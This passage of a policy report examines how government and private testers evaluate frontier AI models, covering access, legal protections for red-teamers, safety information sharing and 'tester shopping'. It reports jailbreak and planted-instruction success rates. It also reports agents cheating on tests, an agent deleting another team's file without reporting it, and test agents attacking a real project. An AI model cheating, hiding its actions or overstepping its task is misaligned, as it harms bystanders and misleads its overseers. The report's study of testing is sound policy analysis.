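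Documents could settle an individual case more quickly. An email in which a company made access to its next model conditional on changes to a report would prove that criticism put access at risk, even if the tester gave in and the company never withheld the model. So would an internal note in which an official advised dropping a finding to protect access. A parliamentary committee with the right to see drafts could look for both. It could also compare which versions of each model the tester received, and for how long, before and after the tester criticised the developer.

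Refuting the claim would require evidence that developers tolerate criticism that harms them. Continued access to Mythos models after the October report is limited evidence of this. Stronger evidence would be a developer giving testers equally early and deep access to its next model after a finding of theirs had delayed a launch or lost it a large customer. Several developers would have to behave this way, because Anthropic advertises its concern for safety and may be unusually tolerant of criticism.

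A change in AISI's publication rules would give the clearest test of the participation condition. Suppose ministers required AISI to publish every serious finding within 90 days, so that its officials no longer decided how candid to be. If developers that had been cooperating then began to send their models late or not at all, and the worst performers withdrew first, the condition would be supported. If they all stayed, AISI's testers would not have needed to hold back to keep their cooperation.

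## Can testers work on released models without the developer's permission?

Once a model is on sale, or its weights are public, a tester can usually examine it without asking anyone. The tester can then publish a harsh report without risking its access to the model. But it can't start until the model is released, and it can't examine some of the most worrying models at all.

### Buying access and downloading weights

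The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so a tester has to buy an account like any other customer. With that account, the tester can judge the product's safeguards but not what the model could do without them. The developer can also change the model at any time or close the account.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A tester can then run the model on its own computers, where the developer can't watch the tests, alter the model or cut off access. The tester can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests, and study its internal workings. British officials asked American companies for this kind of access in 2023 and didn't get it, whereas several Chinese developers now give it to everyone. However, the download doesn't include the developer's training records or internal test results.

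Neither route has to cost much. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs with Opus would cost about $850, a small sum for an institute with £66 million a year. Staff and larger experiments cost far more, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that steeply rising computing costs are putting financial pressure on the people who evaluate the leading models.

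### What CAISI and AISI have learned

Outside tests can correct a developer's account of its own model. DeepSeek's published figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI ran the model on cloud computers in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five fields, from hacking to mathematics. It committed to them in advance so that it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check that it had set the model up correctly.

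On that public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private test of translating software into another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%, respectively. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so a tester with private tests can learn something new even with the same access as everyone else.

AISI ran a narrower test, covering only hacking. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on the network as one released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to 10 months for most of 2025. Defenders can use this gap to estimate how long they have before criminals can download a model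 that hacks as well as today's closed models and has safeguards that are easy to remove.

AISI's finding that V4 Pro was five months behind on short tasks is compatible with CAISI's figure of eight months. CAISI averaged over five fields, and AISI also found V4 Pro weaker on the simulated network.

CAISI has also tested how well Chinese models resist attack. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow instructions planted by an attacker as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

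Another CAISI evaluation shows why testers need to choose the language of their questions carefully. Answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but only 7% when it asked in English. A tester working only in English would have thought the model fairly uncensored.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 was quicker but covered less. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, before the weights were due, and CAISI (2026) says that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of hacking tests. In one of these, models had to exploit 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best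 models did so 20 times on average. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of 10 attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

That test also shows how hard it is to work entirely without developers' permission. The institutes could examine Kimi K3 without Moonshot's cooperation, but to measure how far behind it was, they compared it with American models whose safeguards were switched off. The public can't buy those versions, so the institutes needed the American developers' cooperation.

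### Gray Swan's tracker

Private companies can do this work too. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests with a separate report for each model. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, and the company promises to publish every result.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A customer could use these figures to choose between products, which is hard to do with AISI's reports on general trends.

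Gray Swan has ties to the developers, though. It advertises an unmatched "level of access and trust" across the leading AI companies, and its *Latest News* says that some of them helped to fund the prizes for a contest it announced in October. Gray Swan, which has ranked an OpenAI model first, has ties to OpenAI in particular. Its co-founder Zico Kolter, who also advises AISI's Alignment Project, chairs the safety and security committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

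This doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Gray Swan also developed 12 new benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the article. Nvidia's model then came last in the tracker's test of resistance to planted instructions, with a 94.3% chance of giving way within 15 attacks, which is some evidence of candour. But Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to stop developers from training on them, and this makes its rankings harder for others to check.

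### Terms of service, bans and the law

A tester who buys an account agrees to the developer's terms. OpenAI's terms have prohibited customers from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy has required permission for jailbreaking. But the purpose of many safety tests is to try to break the safeguards, so an honest researcher can look like an attacker and lose the account.

This has discouraged real research. Ars Technica reported in September 2024 that OpenAI was warning people who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, and threatening to cut off their access. Marco Figueroa, who ran programmes at Mozilla that pay people to find faults in AI, complained that the warning he received hindered his safety testing.

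In the United States, criminal law is less of an obstacle than researchers sometimes fear. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to enter a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their access by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy binds only federal prosecutors, and a company can still sue. It is also unclear whether "security research" includes work such as testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

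Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter as written, because it makes unauthorised access a crime and contains no general defence for well-meaning researchers. Dan Jarvis, then security minister, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at creating one. A paying customer who types a hostile prompt has permission to use the service, so a prosecution seems unlikely. The risk of prosecution grows if the test leads an AI agent to break into somebody else's computer.

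Copyright law may also restrict testing. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024, on the advice of the Copyright Office, which thought the researchers' problems came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms. If that is right, an exemption would not have stopped the account bans.

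Downloading the weights avoids most of these difficulties, because the tester has no account to lose and doesn't access anyone's computer without permission. The tester still has to check the licence, but popular open-weight licences put few limits on testing.

### The safe harbour for outside researchers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Since a criminal could also claim to be a researcher, they suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, and that people could appeal against a ban.

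The second promise is probably worth more, because companies rarely sue researchers but an automated system can close an account in seconds. Developers fairly object that an exemption for researchers makes it harder to catch people who really want a weapon. Vetting researchers deals with much of this problem, although a company that did the vetting itself could exclude its harshest critics.

A later paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes at each developer that would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, and a shared centre to pass reports on to every company affected. The shared centre is useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only OpenAI may leave Google's customers exposed.

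Developers have adopted parts of this proposal. After seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI widened its protections to mention research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs fault-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

The most detailed commitment is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers who sign it promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators for testing their models and publishing the findings, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not disrupting the service and following the company's disclosure timetable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a recognised way of showing compliance with the EU's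 AI Act, so breaking the promise could have consequences.

### Does a government tester face the same limits?

In theory, a government tester has somewhat more legal freedom than a university, particularly in the United States. Section 1201 exempts authorised investigative work by federal employees, which might include CAISI's testing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts only law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, and CAISI is neither. British law has similar exemptions for officers who investigate crimes, which AISI's staff don't do. Both governments can also be sued for breach of contract.

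The Justice Department seems very unlikely to prosecute CAISI for jailbreaking a chatbot, but a developer can close the account or decline to sell access. This would be more awkward to do to a government than to a student, because the government could announce it. The tester could ask for a written exemption from the terms, but that would mean asking the developer for permission.

Government testers also have their own reasons to be careful. During AISI's July 2026 exercise, agents under AISI's control acted against real people. A safe harbour from Anthropic or OpenAI would not have protected AISI from a complaint by the maintainer whose project Mythos 5 attacked.

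### What a tester loses

The most obvious drawback of testing after release is the delay. AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3 a week after its launch, and CAISI took 36 days to report on Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer of a closed model can still fix a fault at that point, but if the weights are public, a late warning can only help defenders prepare.

A tester who buys ordinary access also misses capabilities that the developer's safeguards block. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used models with their hacking safeguards disabled. Both models broke into a simulated network in which the designers had deliberately left no way in. An ordinary customer might have got only refusals. Open-weight models are the exception, since testers can remove most of the safeguards themselves. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but it complied after being asked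 a few more times.

A buyer also can't see the developer's internal records. The biggest gap is models the public can't use at all, such as Mythos 5.1. Companies may also use other models internally for months before anyone outside hears of them. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models behind the summer 2026 cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face, were still in development or testing. They say the danger came before "any third-party had access to the model", so a tester who waited for the release would have been too late.

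### Does this strengthen a tester's hand?

The participation condition was based on the assumption that a developer could avoid damaging findings by refusing access. But if the tester can buy access to the model after its release, refusal only delays some of those findings.

Let q be the chance that a tester makes a damaging finding using only the released product. Suppose that it publishes the same share of findings, c, either way, and that each published finding costs the developer the same amount, L. Refusing now carries an expected loss of its own, so the developer takes part as long as

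B + R + c × q × L ≥ K + c × p × L

and the highest candour it will accept is

highest c = (B + R − K) / ((p − q) × L)

In the original example, p was 0.3 and the limit was 0.5. If testers with ordinary access find half as much as testers with early access, q is 0.15 and the limit rises to 1, so the developer will accept a tester that publishes everything. If they find only a fifth as much, q is 0.06 and the limit is about 0.63. For the riskier developer, with p at 0.6, the limit also doubles when q is half of p, from 0.25 to 0.5.

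The effect could be stronger than this, because a report on a fault in a product already on sale would usually do more damage than one on a fault repaired before launch.

But the threat works only if developers believe it, so a tester would need a standing policy of buying and testing every major model whose developer refused early access, and publishing the results. CAISI could hardly make that threat if, as reports in 2026 suggested, it is under orders not to publish. The threat also works only for faults that a customer could find, such as weak safeguards or a tendency to cheat. For a dangerous ability hidden behind a good filter, or a model that never goes on sale, q is close to zero and the developer keeps its bargaining power. These include many of the cases that governments worry about most.

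Even a tester with excellent early access should also buy the released product, using an account the developer can't easily recognise, to check that it matches the version the tester examined.

### Does CAISI criticise only the developers it doesn't need?

If depending on developers for access makes testers timid, they should be harshest about models they can get without permission. CAISI's published record at first seems to fit this pattern. Its evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models all name the Chinese developer and describe the model's weaknesses, while its dozens of tests of American models have produced very little public criticism. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

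There are exceptions. In a study of how models cheat on tests, NIST found three cases of OpenAI's GPT-5 solving a hacking challenge by finding the solution online, and one case of o3 doing so. It found no such cases for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models in the same comparison. In 2024, NIST also joined AISI in criticising the safeguards of a Claude model.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models include some favorable findings. It found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also judged that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models, though GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models.

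CAISI's public criticism falls mainly on foreign developers, but dependence on American companies' goodwill is only one possible reason. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and there is no known equivalent instruction for American ones. AISI depends on the same American companies and still criticises their models, as in the cheating tests that Constantin described. This suggests CAISI's orders from its government explain more of the difference than its need for access does.

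## Do legal protections get companies to share more safety information?

Outside testers can't see a developer's internal records or unreleased models, so they depend on what the developer chooses to tell them. For fifty years, US governments have tried to reduce the legal risk of sharing safety information, mostly in aviation and cybersecurity, with mixed results. NASA now receives around 10,000 confidential reports a month about aviation hazards. A cybersecurity programme with broader legal protections lost about two-thirds of its non-federal participants in four years.

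### What a company fears

Suppose a developer finds that its newest model can guide a user through a difficult step in growing a pathogen, and that its filter misses one in ten such requests. It would make sense to tell a government tester, who might know whether that step matters. But the company's lawyers will see several risks in sharing this information, and each risk has a different legal remedy.

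| What the company fears | Protection |
|---|---|
| Somebody harmed by the model sues, and uses the report to show that the company knew | A limit on liability, or a rule that keeps the report out of court |
| A regulator fines the company for what it admitted | A bar on regulatory use |
| A journalist or a rival gets the report through a public-records request | A records exemption |
| An official leaks the company's secrets | A confidentiality duty, with penalties |
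| The authorities treat sharing with rivals as collusion | A competition-law exemption |

A confidentiality duty that covers only trade secrets does the public little harm, but a limit on liability may leave injured people without compensation.

Most legal protections reduce L, the term in the participation condition for the developer's loss from a damaging finding. In the original example, L was 20 and the developer accepted a tester with candour of up to 0.5. If lawsuits and fines made up 8 of that 20 and a law removed them, the limit would rise to 0.83. But this only helps if the tester stays free to publish. If a secrecy rule stops the tester from publishing, it lowers the tester's candour, and the developer takes part because the public will hear less.

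### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The broadest American model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It allows but doesn't require companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the federal government and each other. These indicators are technical signs of an attack or descriptions of a weakness that attackers could use.

The Act addresses every fear in the table to some degree. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists protection from lawsuits over sharing and exemptions from competition law and from federal and state disclosure laws. Companies also keep their trade-secret rights when they share information, and agencies can't use that information to take enforcement action against their lawful activities. In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the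 threat. To be protected from lawsuits when they share with the government, they generally have to go through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed another extension on 3 February (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). That extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

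In early December 2026 the Act is still in force but expires within days. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years and the Senate version would not. The obstacle is a demand that has little to do with information sharing. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, wants any long extension to include a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains.

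### Did the Act increase sharing?

The Act's protections lapsed for six weeks in 2025, creating a rough natural experiment. If companies shared mainly because of those protections, sharing should have dropped. Computer Weekly reports that the lapse appears to have had a limited effect on actual data sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call a year later that he hadn't seen "too much change".

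The lapse was a weak test, though. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that DHS had promised to keep its sharing system running. Companies also had good reason to expect Congress to restore the law, and information they had shared before the lapse kept its protection. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, an effect that would barely show up in six weeks.

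Figures on the DHS system over a longer period are less kind to the Act. The system, Automated Indicator Sharing, lets members exchange indicators free of charge. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the department's inspector general, gives these numbers:

| Year | Non-federal participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
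|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The Act was in force throughout, so its protections can't explain why participation rose and then fell sharply. The inspector general faulted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs the system and is unrelated to CAISI, for doing too little to recruit members.

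The number of indicators is an even worse guide to companies' willingness to share. It fell in 2022 mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing, and recovered in 2024 mainly because one cybersecurity company joined and supplied more than 80% of the material in each of the two main collections. A tester that counted reports from AI developers could make the same mistake, since one company could submit many reports while the others submitted none.

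Other official reviews are more favourable. *Cybersecurity* (2025), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that policies under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing, and noted that organisations outside the federal government previously had no readily available way to share threat information. The Intelligence Community inspector general's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. But both reviews mostly checked whether agencies had done what the Act required, and they can't separate the effect of the legal protections from that of the free sharing system that came with them, which costs about $1 million a month to run.

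### Protected critical infrastructure information

An older programme offers stronger secrecy but started more slowly. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, owners of power networks, water systems and similar facilities can voluntarily tell DHS about security weaknesses. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) describes the terms. The owner must state that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection. Federal, state and local public records laws then don't apply to the submission, and the Act restricts its use in civil lawsuits. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

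Companies can't use the programme to avoid their other legal duties. A factory that must report its emissions to the government under the Clean Air Act still has to report them, and the 2002 Act doesn't protect that data.

The protections seem legally solid. *PCII Protections from Disclosure*, a DHS page archived in 2016, reports that nobody had successfully challenged them in court. But by January 2006, almost two years after the programme's interim rules took effect, DHS had received only about 290 submissions, though it had trained about 750 people to handle them.

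GAO found that DHS hadn't told companies what information it needed, how it would use it or who would see it. DHS also hadn't shown companies what they would gain, and it hadn't issued any warnings based on what they sent. Companies were reluctant partly because of a lack of trust, which a law can reduce. But they also gained almost nothing by taking part, and keeping their information secret couldn't change that. AISI and CAISI have less of this problem because they find faults that developers want to fix.

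The programme still exists and, according to CISA's *PCII Program at a Glance* (2023), offers companies protection from disclosure laws at all levels of government. The early figures can't show how well it works today.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

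The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted pilots to report such mistakes, but recognised that they wouldn't trust the agency that punishes them (AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA on this). It therefore paid NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. The system began in April 1976, and anybody can use it to report a hazard. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the person, publish many of the reports in a searchable database, and alert the authorities to urgent hazards.

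Besides receiving confidentiality, a pilot who reports breaking a rule can avoid a penalty, such as a suspended licence. According to NASA, this applies only if the violation was inadvertent and raised no question about the pilot's competence, the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the report arrived within 10 days. The law firm Shackelford points out that the FAA can still record a violation, because the programme waives only the sanction. NASA forwards reports about crimes and accidents to the relevant agencies, along with the name of the person who filed them.

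The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. In total, the system has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

This is the best evidence that protection can support sharing on a large scale, but it doesn't show that protection caused the growth. Pilots had confidentiality from the beginning, before reporting grew more than twentyfold. More flights and easier reporting probably account for much of that growth. The waiver does give pilots a personal reason to report, because filing within 10 days can protect them from a suspension. The 2002 Act gave power station owners no comparable benefit.

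Another difference from AI testing is that the system's waiver protects the individuals who file reports rather than their airlines. Pilots filed 69% of the reports in February 2026 and mechanics filed 3%. AISI and CAISI mostly deal with companies, whose lawyers can review what they disclose. The closest equivalent in AI would be a confidential channel through which a developer's engineers could tell an independent body about a fault, with some protection for an engineer who had caused it.

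### What protects AI developers now?

No American law gives AI developers general protections for sharing safety information. The full terms of CAISI's agreements with companies are not public, so outsiders can't check what confidentiality the companies have negotiated. The Freedom of Information Act already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure, and a federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets commits a crime. Neither rule protects a developer from a lawsuit or stops a regulator from using what the developer told CAISI.

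AISI is part of a government department, so the UK Freedom of Information Act applies to it. The department can refuse to release information that a company gave in confidence. It can also refuse if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, but it must then weigh the public interest in releasing the information. AISI keeps companies' confidential information from the competition and communications regulators, which has much the same effect as barring those regulators from using it.

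The 2015 Act covers some AI faults, probably including the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. It is unlikely to cover a finding that a model gives good advice on pathogens, because that is not a threat to a computer system. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but that Congress should add distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model by training another on its answers. Even if a fault qualifies, a developer that reported it only to CAISI might not get the Act's protection from lawsuits, because CAISI is in the Commerce Department, not DHS.

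California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, instead makes reporting compulsory and protects the reports. Developers of the most computationally demanding models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

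SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public-records law but gives developers no immunity from lawsuits. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law comes a little closer to NASA's system by forbidding retaliation against certain employees who report serious dangers and requiring large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

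The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and requires officials to protect the developers' trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission can also fine developers, so they report to the body that may punish them, an arrangement the FAA tried to avoid in 1976. The Act limits fines in its regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under official supervision. Authorities can't fine a company under the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but the company remains liable for any harm to other people.

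Recent American proposals would mostly extend the cybersecurity model. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre, led by DHS with help from CAISI, where companies would share information on threats to AI security. In November 2026, 35 business groups cited the growing hacking abilities of AI systems in arguing for renewing the 2015 Act for ten years, according to Starks. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead shield developers from some lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish details of how their models work and what they were designed to do. The public would lose some rights to sue and get information in return, whereas confidential reporting gives the information only to officials.

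Competition law has received less attention. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The 2015 Act's exemption from competition law probably covers a warning about a new method of attack, as long as the Act remains in force. It is much less likely to cover an agreement among rivals to delay their releases until they have all fixed the same fault, even though such an agreement might do more for safety.

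### Can protection bury a known danger?

The main objection to these laws is that a company could report a danger, gain protection, and then leave the danger in place. Officials would know about it but couldn't tell anyone, and people harmed later couldn't use the report in court. In the infrastructure programme's early years, DHS collected hundreds of reports about weaknesses and issued no warnings, which gives the objection some support.

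Under the 2015 Act, a company that receives a threat indicator has no new duty to act on it. A similar rule for AI would reassure a developer that worries about a negligence claim if it ignores a private warning from AISI, but it would also remove one of the developer's reasons to act on the warning. A government could reduce this problem by making the protection expire unless the developer fixes the fault, or explains why it won't, within a fixed time.

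However, companies can also hide dangers without legal protections. The airline whose crew almost hit the mountain in 1974 had no protected way to tell its rivals, which didn't find out until after the crash. If a developer would otherwise have kept quiet, a confidential report at least lets officials act.

NASA avoids most of the problem by publishing the hazard without identifying the person. That is easy with thousands of pilots, but much harder with the five developers that have agreements with CAISI. A report that "a leading model released in September" could bypass its own monitoring would identify the developer to anyone who followed the industry. If officials removed enough detail to prevent this, the warning might be too vague for other developers to use. California's Office of Emergency Services will have the same difficulty with the anonymised annual incident summaries that SB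 53 requires from 2027.

### Protecting the report or the facts

A law that protects the facts in a company's report, rather than only the act of reporting, can let the company keep evidence from being used against it by including that evidence in a report. If the law protects only the act of reporting, nobody can use the report against the company, but they can still use the same facts if they learn them some other way.

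The US Supreme Court made this distinction in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). A county in Washington State had asked for federal money to make a road junction safer. Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a crash there in 1996, and he wanted the county's records of earlier accidents. So that local authorities wouldn't be afraid to identify their most dangerous roads, federal law kept information they collected for such applications out of court. The Court held that the county's public works department could withhold accident reports it had obtained for the application. But if the sheriff had written those reports for police purposes, the sheriff's own copies weren't protected. Applying for the money therefore left the county no worse off in court, and the facts about the junction remained available.

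A law for AI could work the same way. Suppose a developer writes to CAISI that one of its agents broke into another company's systems. The law could keep that letter out of court and away from regulators, while still letting courts and regulators obtain the developer's activity logs. The attacked company could still sue and demand the logs.

This narrower protection will reassure developers less, because the logs may be more damaging than the letter. But the logs exist whether or not a developer tells CAISI, so they give the developer little extra reason to stay silent. The law needs to remove the risk that reporting adds.

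Victims also have to know that there is information to request. A company whose systems an agent has broken into may notice the attack and demand the logs, but a patient who received subtly bad medical advice from a model probably wouldn't suspect a known fault. If the report is secret and nobody issues a warning, the facts can stay hidden even though the law allows victims to obtain them. A rule that protects the developer's report therefore needs a separate duty to warn the people at risk. Officials could meet that duty by describing the danger without releasing the report.

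## Do several government testers check each other, or let developers choose?

Having several government testers should help, because one may find a fault that another misses. But developers might also engage in "tester shopping", where they go to the most lenient tester or publicise only their best result.

### Who tests the same models?

AISI and CAISI overlap the most. CAISI has agreements with five developers. CEPA lists all of them except xAI as having agreed to share models with AISI before release.

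Specialists from the National Security Agency and CISA helped CAISI test the hacking skills of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and the US government has run a separate classified benchmarking process since June 2026. A developer would probably gain little by playing these agencies off against each other, since they answer to the same president.

The EU's AI Office has been able to run its own evaluations under the AI Act since August 2026, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). A developer that sells in Europe therefore can't choose to avoid the Office. But EU bodies don't always get early access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did.

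AISI, CAISI and the AI Office belong to an international network with the institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Most of the other members have no publicly known early access to the leading American models. Singapore, though, signed an agreement with Microsoft in June 2026 to work on testing (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety*). AISI was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to assess its original Mythos model.

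Coverage also varies by developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes developers' participation in safety testing as "neither universal nor consistent", and its authors knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before release.

### When do more testers help?

Tester shopping works best under three conditions:

- The developer chooses which tester sees the model.
- Bad results, and tests that the developer declined, stay hidden.
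- Customers and politicians treat all the testers as equally good.

Developers can choose their testers, because every tester except the AI Office needs their consent. They can also hide a bad result fairly easily, because neither AISI nor CAISI publishes a full list of the models it has tested or failed to get access to. How audiences compare testers is harder to know, but few customers who hear that a government has tested a model will ask how strict that government's testers are.

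Take the honest tester from the earlier example, which passes 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, and suppose there are three like it whose mistakes are unrelated. A dangerous model has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8³), but only a 0.8% chance of passing all three tests (0.2³). If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and all three testers examine every model, the average results are:

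| Passes out of three | Safe models | Dangerous models | Risk that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 771.6 | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 121.8 | 9.6 | 7% |
| 1 | 6.4 | 38.4 | 86% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 99.8% |

If the testers publish all their results, three passes are far more reassuring than one. A single failure is not cause for alarm, because about 128 of the 900 safe models fail at least one test.

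Now suppose that each developer publishes one pass and hides its other results. Almost all the safe models and 49 of the dangerous ones have a pass to publish, so the risk after a published pass is 5.1%, compared with 2.3% with only one tester. With ten testers, 89% of dangerous models would get at least one pass, and the risk after a published pass would be 9%, barely below the 10% that people would assume without any test. Adding honest testers can therefore make a pass nearly uninformative if developers choose which results to publish.

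All this assumes that the testers make unrelated mistakes. If they use the same methods, they will tend to miss the same dangers. Suppose that for some share of models the three testers always reach the same verdict, and that for the rest their mistakes are unrelated:

| Share of models with identical verdicts | Dangerous model gets at least one pass | Dangerous model passes all three |
|---|---|---|
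| None | 49% | 0.8% |
| Half | 34% | 10% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

When government testers share methods, they disagree less, so developers gain less by choosing among them. But passes from three testers are then less reassuring, and if their verdicts are always identical, the second and third tests add nothing.

### What have the joint tests found?

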